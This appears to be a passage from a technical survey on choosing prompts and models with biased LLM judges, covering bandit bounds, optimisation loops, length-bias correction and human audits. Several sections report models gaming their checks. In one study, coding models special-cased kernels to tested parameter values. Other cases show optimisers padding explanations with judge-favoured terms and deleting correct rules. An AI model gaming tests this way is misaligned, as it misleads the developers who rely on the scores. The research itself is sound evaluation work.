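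In the revised version of the original paper, none of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs certified a winner within 2,000 rounds. The intervals were still about 11 wide, even though scores range only from 0 to 1, because the method allows for the worst case, in which a rarely audited answer gets a very large correction. Despite these wide intervals, the average selection loss fell from 0.069 after 100 rounds to 0.013 after 2,000. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore benefit from the method even if it never certifies a winner.

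The same paper offers a faster method that assumes the data follow one of a few fully specified probability models. When the researchers shifted the true probabilities by 0.025, this method chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs.

Results with real language models depended on how far apart the options were. In the extended version, PP-LUCB picked the best of three combinations of model and prompt for sorting customer-support tickets in all 40 trials, with a 10% audit rate. This test was easy because a penalty for long answers separated the three combinations, which were about equally accurate. On MT-Bench, PP-LUCB identified GPT-4 as the best of six models only 32% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

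The revised version of the original paper gives a more current example of prompt selection. Ao and colleagues compared two prompts for Claude Fable 5.1 and two for an Astra model on 385 banking queries, each belonging to one of 77 categories. One trusted label per query was enough to check all four answers. All four combinations of model and prompt gave the same answer to 338 queries, so labels for those couldn't affect the comparison. Random sampling needed 222 labels on average to establish with 95% confidence that the chosen combination was within 1 percentage point of the best. Sampling only the 47 disputed queries needed 28, and choosing adaptively among those needed 24. Most of the saving therefore came from skipping the queries with unanimous answers, which doesn't require a bandit.

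### When candidates share information

All the methods so far estimate each candidate from its own scores, so the loss from bias stays within 2b however the bandit divides its judgments. With thousands of possible prompts, a developer may instead describe each one by d features and fit a formula that predicts scores for prompts the judge has not evaluated. This takes far fewer judgments, but it can multiply the bias.

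Suppose a prompt can include any of three optional instructions, and each instruction adds a fixed amount to quality or takes it away. With the quality of the bare prompt, that makes four unknowns, so d = 4. The developer judges the three prompts that have one instruction each and the prompt that has all three. The bare prompt's quality then follows by arithmetic:

bare = ½ × (only 1 + only 2 + only 3 − all three)

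If the judge overrates each single-instruction prompt by 3 points and underrates the full prompt by 3, the estimate for the bare prompt is too high by ½ × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 6 points, even though no measured score was wrong by more than 3. The developer may then prefer the bare prompt to the full one even if it is almost 9 points worse. With direct scores, the limit is 2b, or 6 points.

The factor of 2 here is √d, with d = 4. The prediction uses three weights of ½ and one of −½, whose squares sum to 1 and whose absolute values sum to 2. In general, if the squares of d weights sum to 1, their absolute values can sum to as much as √d. The bias is largest when every error shifts the prediction in the same direction.

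Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, proved a similar limit for any set of features. If quality follows the formula exactly, a developer can keep the error in every prediction within b√(2d) by judging a well-chosen set of at most about 4d × log log d + 16 candidates. With b = 3 and d = 8, a prediction can be wrong by up to 12 points and the selection loss can reach 24. If the formula can be wrong by up to m points, the limit on each prediction's error rises to m + (m + b)√(2d).

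Judging a few more candidates doesn't necessarily help. Building on an argument by Du and colleagues, Lattimore and colleagues show that keeping the loss close to the formula's own error can require judging about half the candidates on average, even when there are far more candidates than features. In their example, one candidate is excellent and the rest are equally poor. Whichever candidate is excellent, some formula based on the features is nearly right about all of them, so the features give almost no help in finding the excellent one.

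The same √d factor appears when a system keeps choosing and learning over T rounds. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives a method whose total loss is, up to constants and logarithms, d√T + ε√d × T, where ε is the typical error of the best formula. Per round, the loss due to learning shrinks as d/√T, but ε√d remains however long the system runs. Unlike earlier methods, this one does not require ε in advance.

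These are worst cases, which arise when the features don't capture the biases and the biases happen to add up. If the four biases in the prompt example had independent random signs, the typical error for the bare prompt would be 3 points, the same as for a prompt that the judge had scored. The bias is also not multiplied if the features account for it, for example if each instruction makes answers longer and the judge adds a fixed bonus for each instruction. The formula then reproduces the judge's score for every prompt, and the loss is again at most 2b.

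Eight saved checkpoints, each with its own scores, are separate arms. A developer who scores a few checkpoints from a long training run and fits a curve to predict the others is sharing information between checkpoints, but the factor for a three-parameter curve is only √6, or about 2.4. The factor can be much larger in prompt search. If a program represents each prompt by 768 numbers and fits a linear formula to them, the factor is about 39, and a 1-point bias leaves almost no useful guarantee on a 100-point scale. Directly scoring the prompts that the formula ranks highest restores the 2b limit among those prompts, but it can't recover a better prompt that the formula ranked too low to be scored.

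## Repeated selection with the same judge

Many systems select repeatedly, starting each round from the previous winner. The keep-if-better loops described earlier, which many prompt optimisers use, are one example. In evolutionary search, a language model edits the top scorers in a small population to produce the next generation. In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, then keeps the new version if it scores it higher. Developers can also train a model on the answers it rated best, then have the new model write and judge the next batch.

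In all these cases, new candidates resemble the last winner. If a prompt won partly because it asks for bullet points, its rewrites will usually ask for them too, and the next round can add another feature that raises the judge's score.

### How bias builds up

In animal breeding, the breeder's equation is:

inherited gain = heritable share of the variance × parents' lead

Hu and Tang derive it for noisy scores, where only quality is heritable. With a biased judge, bias is heritable too, because a rewrite usually keeps the features of the text that cause it. Suppose quality and bias vary independently and normally around the last winner, and the average new candidate is as good as that winner. Each round then repeats the one-round calculation for normally distributed bias, so its gain divides between quality and bias in proportion to their variances. The gain in bias is again expected maximum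 × bias variance / spread of scores. Trying more candidates or asking more questions increases both gains without changing their ratio. If quality and bias are correlated, their covariance is added to each variance.

Extra rounds add far more bias than extra candidates do. If the spreads stay constant, five rounds of 16 candidates add bias equal to 8.8 (5 × 1.77) times the ratio of bias variance to the spread of scores. A single round with 80 candidates adds only 2.4 times that ratio.

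Candidates usually differ less in quality in later rounds, because the easy improvements come first. In the next example, each round has 16 candidates and no noise. The spread in bias stays at 1 point, while the spread in quality starts at 4 points and halves every round.

| Round | Quality spread | Gain in quality | Gain in bias | Bias as share of the round's gain | Total quality gain | Total bias gain |
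|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 6% | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 94% | 11.8 | 5.8 |

The winner's score rises by 7.3, 3.9, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.8 points in the five rounds. The last two rounds add 3.8 points to the score but only 0.5 to quality, although to the developer the scores look like steady progress with diminishing returns. Once quality stops varying, the score can keep rising by 1.77 points a round from bias alone.

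Some biases also reach a limit. Another instruction to use markdown adds little to the score of a prompt that already produces it everywhere, whereas answers can keep getting longer. If the variation in bias shrinks at the same rate as the variation in quality, bias contributes a constant share of each round's gain.

The 2b limit still applies. Without noise, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions never lowers the score, so quality falls by at most B(end) − B(start). But many rounds of rewriting can produce text unlike anything the developer has checked, which makes b even harder to know.

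### A loop with noise but no bias

Hu and Tang studied repeated selection using models that rewrote their own instructions and a scorer with no preferences to exploit, a program that checked answers against known labels. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer sought (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In the main study, which the researchers planned in writing before the first run, Qwen2.5 models started from a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model received four mistakes and then wrote new versions of the instruction. Each loop reused the same 16, 64 or 256 questions, and the researchers measured true accuracy on another 600.

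The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. Overstatement is the final score on the reused questions minus accuracy on the 600.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
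| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, versus 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. On Banking77, the 16-question loops appeared to gain 12.5 points, but true accuracy did not improve. Using more questions also produced better instructions on TREC, but no detectable improvement on the other two tasks.

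Most rewrites after the first round were harmful. In separate runs, Hu and Tang measured the true effect of every rewrite. On TREC, the first rewrites usually improved on the one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current version, depending on the task and model, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points.

The five-round example therefore made an optimistic assumption that the average rewrite is as good as the version it replaces. If the average rewrite in round 5 were 1 point worse, the top-scoring rewrite would score 0.8 points higher than the version it replaces, but its quality would be 0.9 points lower. A biased judge can thus make a loop accept changes that lower quality on average, even without noise.

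In Hu and Tang's loops, the overstatement grew quickly and then slowed. With 16 questions, it averaged 7.6 points above its starting level in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 points above in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 points above in the last ten rounds.

The slowdown may occur because a current version that scored well by luck is hard to replace. Suppose the current instructions are 60% accurate but score 70% on the reused questions. A rewrite with 65% accuracy and average luck looks 5 points worse, so the loop rejects it. To be accepted, a rewrite with average luck must be more than 10 points more accurate than the current version, though the margin is smaller for rewrites that get the same lucky questions right. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Consistent with this, when a change replaced an already selected version, its measured gain with 16 questions was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with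 the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model gives for fresh questions.

It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. In the last ten rounds of the runs that measured every rewrite, 14% of rewrites had a measured true effect between 0 and 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But effects that small are within the measurement error. Hu and Tang tried drawing new questions every round in only one setting, and it didn't improve the final result.

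A biased judge creates a similar threshold, and new questions don't lower it. If the judge gives the current prompt 5 extra points for its bullet points, a rewrite without them must be more than 5 points better to replace it. A rewrite that keeps the bullet points doesn't have to make up that difference, so once the loop has selected for a bias, it tends to preserve it.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help over whole runs. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with greedy acceptance, which keeps the top-scoring candidate if it beats the current version. With 16 questions, a rule that used pilot data to shrink measured gains finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Either difference could be due to chance.

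On TREC, a standard significance test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. Sixteen questions rarely provide enough evidence to pass such a test. Over eight runs with the smaller model, the test accepted only two changes, while greedy acceptance kept 22, of which only four were harmful. On this task, the test lost more by rejecting helpful changes than it gained by rejecting harmful ones.

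Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published prompt optimisers, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. One of them, GEPA, rewrites instructions after analysing failures. When it chose its final prompt using 16 questions, its scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. The true gains were 19.2 and 1.2. Starting from its own best prompts, GEPA appeared to gain another 25 points on each task, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

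GEPA's true gains were no larger with 256 questions than with 16, even though its scores were far more accurate. For the same number of scored answers, the 16-question version analysed about ten times as many batches of failures, which also took more computing. The other optimiser, MIPROv2, chooses from a largely fixed set of proposals and benefited from more questions, gaining 11.4 points on TREC with 256 and 5.8 with 16. A small test set can therefore be good enough for a search that generates many new proposals, as long as nobody reports the search's own score as the result.

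### Loops that selected for the scorer's errors

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on legal and commercial work. In one case, an agent flagged faulty contract clauses and explained each decision, and a judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

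The size of that jump is uncertain because the figures come from single runs, and the test sets with this kind of judging had only 9 to 19 cases. No single number of cases in that range can produce both percentages, so the number of explanations judged probably changed. Wahi reports that this type of judge failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low. But neither problem is evidence that the agent got better at its job.

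Loops can also select for errors in the reference answers. In another of Wahi's cases, a software fault had labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked its answer wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

The program that processes the scores can cause the same problem. In an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the resulting verdicts and recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s differed from human ratings by an average of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's scores, so the tuning loop kept the broken prompt.

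Self-refinement gives more direct evidence that bias grows over rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated Yoruba sentences into English and then revised their translations ten times, keeping a revision only if the same model scored it higher. A human rater found no measurable improvement, but the gap between the models' scores and the rater's, measured on a 25-point scale, widened.

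| Model | Gap before revision | Gap after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

In one example, GPT-4 and the human both deducted 11 points from the first translation. After two revisions that changed little except the wording, GPT-4 deducted nothing, while the human still deducted 11.

This evidence comes from one rater and 50 translations per model at each stage. Some of the widening may also be luck, if the judge's scores used to accept revisions were also the ones compared with the rater's. Having the judge score the final translations again would separate that luck from bias.

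Self-refinement did improve quality when there was still room for improvement. In another task, where a text had to include about 30 given words, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then stopped rising as the bias in its self-assessment grew. The five-round example follows the same pattern, in which quality improves early and later rounds mostly add bias.

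A loop with only a language-model judge may still produce large real gains if the judge checks concrete requirements. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each task into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title, and ran three rounds of evolutionary search with four candidates. On a test of complex instructions, 95% of the answers from the search met every requirement, compared with 72% from a single attempt. But on two of the four benchmarks, the same judge guided the search and gave the final scores, so any bias in the judge would count as improvement there.

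Automatic tests can have exploitable errors too. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. A program checked each kernel's output and timed it on a few fixed settings, such as particular problem sizes, and the loop kept every version that beat the previous best. Of the 53 final kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting version, 16 (30%) were wrong, slower, or less than 5% faster on a setting the loop had never measured.

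In one case, one parameter was 2 in every test setting, and Opus 4.7 wrote special code for that value. Its kernel ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tests but 10% slower when the parameter was 3. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the tests, and the task descriptions called for code that worked across settings.

According to Gallego's audit, nine of the 16 failures were code tuned for the tested settings, two gave wrong results on untested settings, and three used methods that suited only the test data. The other two were genuine improvements, but they produced no visible speedup because the chip was already near its maximum speed. Without those two, 26% of wins depended on the tests. However, four more kernels passed the final check only because the task description revealed the hidden setting or a standard list of values made it easy to guess. The experiment used one type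 of chip and ran each combination of model and task once, so the rates are imprecise.

Timing these kernels again on the same settings would give the same misleading speeds, just as scoring again with the same judge repeats its bias. Testing on a single new setting was enough to reveal the problem in most of the kernels. A judge's bias toward certain phrases is harder to detect because it also affects scores on new questions.

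### Training on self-judged answers

Early attempts to train models on their own judgments produced steadily longer answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of 5. They trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model. Over two rounds, the average answer became 2.3 times as long, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

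Part of the improvement was probably real. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models by a growing margin. The model's verdicts agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs after training, up from 78.7%, so its judging did not get worse as its answers grew longer. But the human comparison did not control for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain.

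Later experiments reported win rates adjusted for length. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a separate reward model acted as judge. After three rounds without a length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition, and the length-adjusted win rate was far below the raw win rate. With a length penalty, answers grew little in length.

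*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports three rounds of self-judged training on a Llama-3-8B model.

| Round | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 16.9% |

The third round made the model worse on both measures. The raw figure fell only about half as much, so longer answers probably hid part of the decline. The experiment used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding, a successor to self-rewarding, also trains the model's judging and explicitly counters length bias.

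Some methods do without a written verdict. In 

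## Detecting and correcting the bias

A developer who suspects that a judge favours long answers can try to estimate the preference from the judge's own verdicts and subtract it. This often fails because the verdicts don't contain the necessary information. To get it, the developer needs specially written answers or trusted labels.

### Why verdicts can't separate quality from length

Arena's style control adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work when each candidate is a single answer with a fixed length. Their model gives the probability that the judge prefers answer i, shown first, to answer j as

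P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(θᵢ − θⱼ) + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ]))

where θ is quality, x is length, c is the judge's bonus for length and κ is its bonus for coming first. Now choose any number δ, add δx to each answer's quality and subtract δ from c. The expression in square brackets becomes

(θᵢ + δxᵢ) − (θⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

and the δ terms cancel. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no number of verdicts can favour one value of c over another. The verdicts determine only the sum θ + cx and the position bonus κ, which shows up when the judge sees the same pair in both orders.

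In this invented example, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one.

| Answer | Length x | Strength in the verdicts | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| L | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| M | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The verdicts fit the last two columns equally well, but K is the best answer in one and L is the best in the other. The impossibility theorem for bandits covered biases of any kind. This proof shows that knowing which feature triggers the bias doesn't help.

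Software still reports a value for c because it also uses a prior that favours small values of quality and bias. The estimate is then roughly the slope of a line fitted to the answers' strengths plotted against their lengths. Using this prior amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to length, so any link between length and winning is counted as bias.

If that assumption is wrong, and each extra unit of length goes with k more units of real quality on average, the estimated bonus is about c + k per unit. Subtracting this bonus for an answer of length x leaves a strength of about θ − kx, so the correction replaces an undeserved bonus of c per unit with an undeserved penalty of k. When longer answers really are better, the correction can improve the ranking only if k is smaller than c.

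### When the correction helps

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on lists whose best answers were known. Each list had 30 answers to one factual question. The answers were built from true and false statements, and exactly five had no false statements. About half the answers, chosen regardless of quality, also had authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. Fifteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. Recall is the share of the five best answers that end up in the top five, and picking at random gives a recall of 0.17.

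| Judge | Lists | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

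The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the first five judges, which are all cheap to run. Only Llama and Qwen judged enough lists for their individual gains to be statistically significant, but the average gain across the five was also significant. Without the correction, neither adding more comparisons nor swapping the order of the answers raised these judges' recall. A simpler correction, which subtracts the part of an answer's strength that its length predicts, did as well as the full model.

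The stronger judges had no room to improve, but they could still be biased. DeepSeek-V4-flash had an estimated length bonus of 0.63, about two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's, and still found all five best answers. Its bias was presumably smaller than the gap in quality between the fifth answer and the sixth. The same bias could change the winner among candidates that are closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 judged only one list each, so there is very little evidence about them.

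In these lists, length was unrelated to quality, as the prior assumes. On real data, the correction did harm when good answers tended to be longer. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven ranked answers to each prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 ranked Nectar's answers and rewards detail, so some of that apparent harm could come from a length bias in its rankings.

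In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality reached a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings. A developer can't calculate this correlation without trusted labels.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

One way to measure the length bonus, c, is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Quality then cancels, so the judge's preference between the two versions depends only on c and the position bonus. Showing each pair in both orders removes the position bonus. If the judge then picks the long version 80% of the time, c is about ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for that difference in length.

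Xu and colleagues collected verdicts on such pairs from four judges and analysed them twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with one quality for both. They then measured how much the model's natural log-likelihood dropped as c moved up to 1 away from its best value. A drop of 3 means the verdicts are about 20 times less likely under the model. With separate qualities, the drop was zero in all 48 pools of answers, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. With shared qualities, it grew from 10.8 for 8 pairs of versions to 172.7 for 40 pairs.

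The verdicts were identical, so the extra information came entirely from knowing that both versions were equally good. If the long version is clearer, this design counts the clarity as bias. Soumik's padded pairs have the same limitation. A test that pads answers only with obvious filler could also miss the bias, because GPT-4o-mini marked down such answers but preferred elaborated answers to equally good plain ones every time.

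### Checking the correction against a few trusted labels

If rewriting the answers isn't practical, a developer can use trusted verdicts on a few pairs, which Xu and colleagues call anchors, to decide whether to apply the correction. They apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule with five judges on 60 pools, drawing 100 random sets of anchors for each pool.

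| Anchors | Correction turned on when length was irrelevant to quality | Recall in those pools | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0.74 | 0 |

Recall was 0.61 with no correction and 0.85 with the correction always applied. Using 40 anchors achieved a little over 60% of that possible gain. The rule almost never did harm, and it failed in none of the 60 pools, though this result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

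Forty anchors from a stronger judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on the whole list. The anchors are only as accurate as that stronger judge, however. If it also favours long answers, its anchors will tend to agree with the uncorrected ranking.

### A joint model of several biases

Katoch and colleagues seem to contradict the proof. They report better rankings from fewer comparisons when they add terms for position, length and the judge's own model family to the Bradley-Terry model and combine pairwise verdicts with scores.

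The two papers define a candidate differently. In the proof, a candidate is a single answer with its own quality and length. Katoch and colleagues rank models, each of which has a single strength but writes many answers of different lengths. Like Arena's style control, the joint model can therefore estimate the length bonus from the variation within each model's answers, provided that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If the longer answers are better because they contain more useful content, the joint model treats some real quality as bias. Because it relies on having many answers from each candidate, the joint model is better suited to choosing among models or prompts than among single answers, as in best-of-n.

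For MT-Bench, they estimate a bonus of 0.163 for each standard deviation of extra length, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win 54% of the time. The bonus for belonging to the judge's family is 0.411, which would raise the win rate between equally good answers to 60%, but this estimate has no confidence interval. Unlike length, family membership is the same for all of a model's answers, so estimating the family bonus requires judges from several families, as in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. The MT-Bench verdicts came from GPT-4. Unless other judges also contributed, the proof applies, and the estimate of the family bonus depends on the fitting method's penalty for large values, which acts like a prior.

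Katoch and colleagues report that models from the judge's provider got the largest upward corrections. This is also puzzling, because removing a bonus for models in the judge's own family should lower their ratings. The other terms in the statistical model might explain the result.

The corrected and uncorrected rankings on MT-Bench order about 10% of model pairs differently, but this analysis has no known true ranking to show which is right. The evidence that correction improves rankings comes from simulations with 30 models, in which the joint model needed fewer comparisons than plain win rates to reach the same accuracy. When some models were compared much more often than others, win rates never became as accurate as the joint model. The simulations are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether those assumptions hold for real judges.

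### Fresh questions and repeated splits

All the methods so far target a bias that the developer has already identified. Scoring the winner on fresh questions doesn't require knowing the bias, but like shrinkage, it removes only noise.

Splitting the questions only once, into one part for choosing and another for testing, can give an unlucky result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu et al.) presents SIREN, a method that averages over ten splits. SIREN starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and questions that the search never used. In each split, it weights the candidates by their scores on one half of the questions and calculates the weighted average of their scores on the other half. It then estimates the uncertainty by giving the questions random weights, without running the search again.

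The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models and two ways of searching for prompts. They compared each method's estimate with the average result over 100,000 random splits. The top prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the reference, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 167 of 176 cases, SIREN also agreed with the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 109 cases for the top prompt's score.

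This comparison favors SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. These are proportional to e^score, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%, and the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The top prompt may be better than that average, so part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may reflect a real difference rather than luck. A developer who plans to use only the top prompt should give high scores much more weight or test that prompt on fresh questions.

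The questions in this experiment had answer keys. With a biased judge, SIREN would give a more reliable estimate of quality plus bias.

### Randomly chosen human audits

Audits can remove bias without anyone knowing its cause, as PP-LUCB does for bandits. Its estimate is a version of prediction-powered inference, which has a simpler formula when every answer has the same chance of an audit:

estimated quality = judge's average score + average of (human score − judge's score) in the audited sample

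On average, the second term removes the judge's bias, however large it is.

Some noise remains. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate for N judge-only answers and n audited ones:

variance = variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (judge − human) / n

Judge scores are inexpensive, so a developer can collect enough of them to make the first term small, but the second term shrinks only with more audits. If the judge is so erratic that this estimate is noisier than one based on the human scores alone, a weighted average of the two estimates is at least as precise as the human-only estimate.

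*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. It also advises tuning the judge's prompt on separate data, since a judge tuned on the audited answers will look more accurate than it is. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate in advance how many audits are needed.

Developers often watch results as they arrive and stop when the margin of error looks small enough, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops intervals that stay valid whenever the developer stops. The guarantee comes from randomly choosing which judgments humans audit, so it holds even if the judges are biased or all make the same mistakes. Bad judges only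 increase the number of audits needed.

On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human votes, with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best existing method needed 1,100. Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels than fixing the sample size in advance. With a fixed sample size and an agreement rate of about 62%, the standard formula gives about 360 labels for the same width, without using a judge.

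In simulations, Gao and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which answers to audit. Concentrating on answers where the judges disagreed was much worse than choosing at random, because it rarely audits the answers that all the judges get wrong. The best method was to audit answers in proportion to how unpredictable the human label was, which needed about 10% fewer labels than a uniform random sample.

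### How many human labels a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's and people's scores on one candidate's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when scores are pass-or-fail and people label randomly chosen answers, no unbiased method can make each human label as useful as more than 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels can therefore do the work of at most 133, and at 0.9, at most 526.

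Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Using the judge then makes each human label worth at most two labels used alone, however many answers the judge scores.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge misgrades 10 of its answers. The judge is most useful if it fails all 10 wrong answers and also fails 10 right ones. Even then, only half the answers it fails are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead passes 5 wrong answers and fails 5 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25. At that ρ², *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends improving the judge or using the human labels alone.

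In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of a label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little.

The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares judge-assisted audits with audits that use only the answering model's confidence to choose what to check. Which kind of audit costs less depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and on the relative costs of judging and human review.

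A high agreement rate can't replace a high ρ, because a judge that passes nearly every answer agrees with the truth about 90% of the time on a model with 90% accuracy, yet gives the developer almost no information. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that grades 85% of each model's answers correctly can still have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction, so the 2b limit on selection loss is 30 points.

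Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge weaker than the candidates reverses their order. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Both candidates get those 80 right too. The weaker candidate gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, for a true score of 85, and the stronger one gets 15, for a true score of 95. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so a candidate earns a point there only by giving the same wrong answer as the judge. The weaker candidate therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95, and the stronger one scores 80 + 5 = 85.

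### An audit of two finalists

Suppose two prompts, F and G, are the finalists. The judge passes or fails their answers to 20,000 new questions, and F's pass rate is 3 points higher. To find out how much of that lead is due to the judge's bias, the developer picks another 200 questions at random and has both the judge and people grade the two prompts' answers.

On the 200 audited questions, the judge puts F ahead by 3.5 points, while the people put G ahead by 1 point. The judge's bias therefore favours F by an estimated 4.5 points. Subtracting this from F's 3-point lead puts G ahead by 1.5 points.

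The developer shouldn't switch to G yet. Suppose the judge's comparison differed from the people's on 25 of the 200 questions, 17 times in F's favour and 8 times in G's. The variance of the difference is 25/200 − 0.045², or 0.123 per question. The standard error is √(0.123/200), or 2.5 points, so the margin of error is 4.9 points. The true result could be anything from G leading by 6.4 points to F leading by 3.4.

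To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = 7.85 × variance / gap² = 7.85 × 0.123 / 0.03² ≈ 1,070

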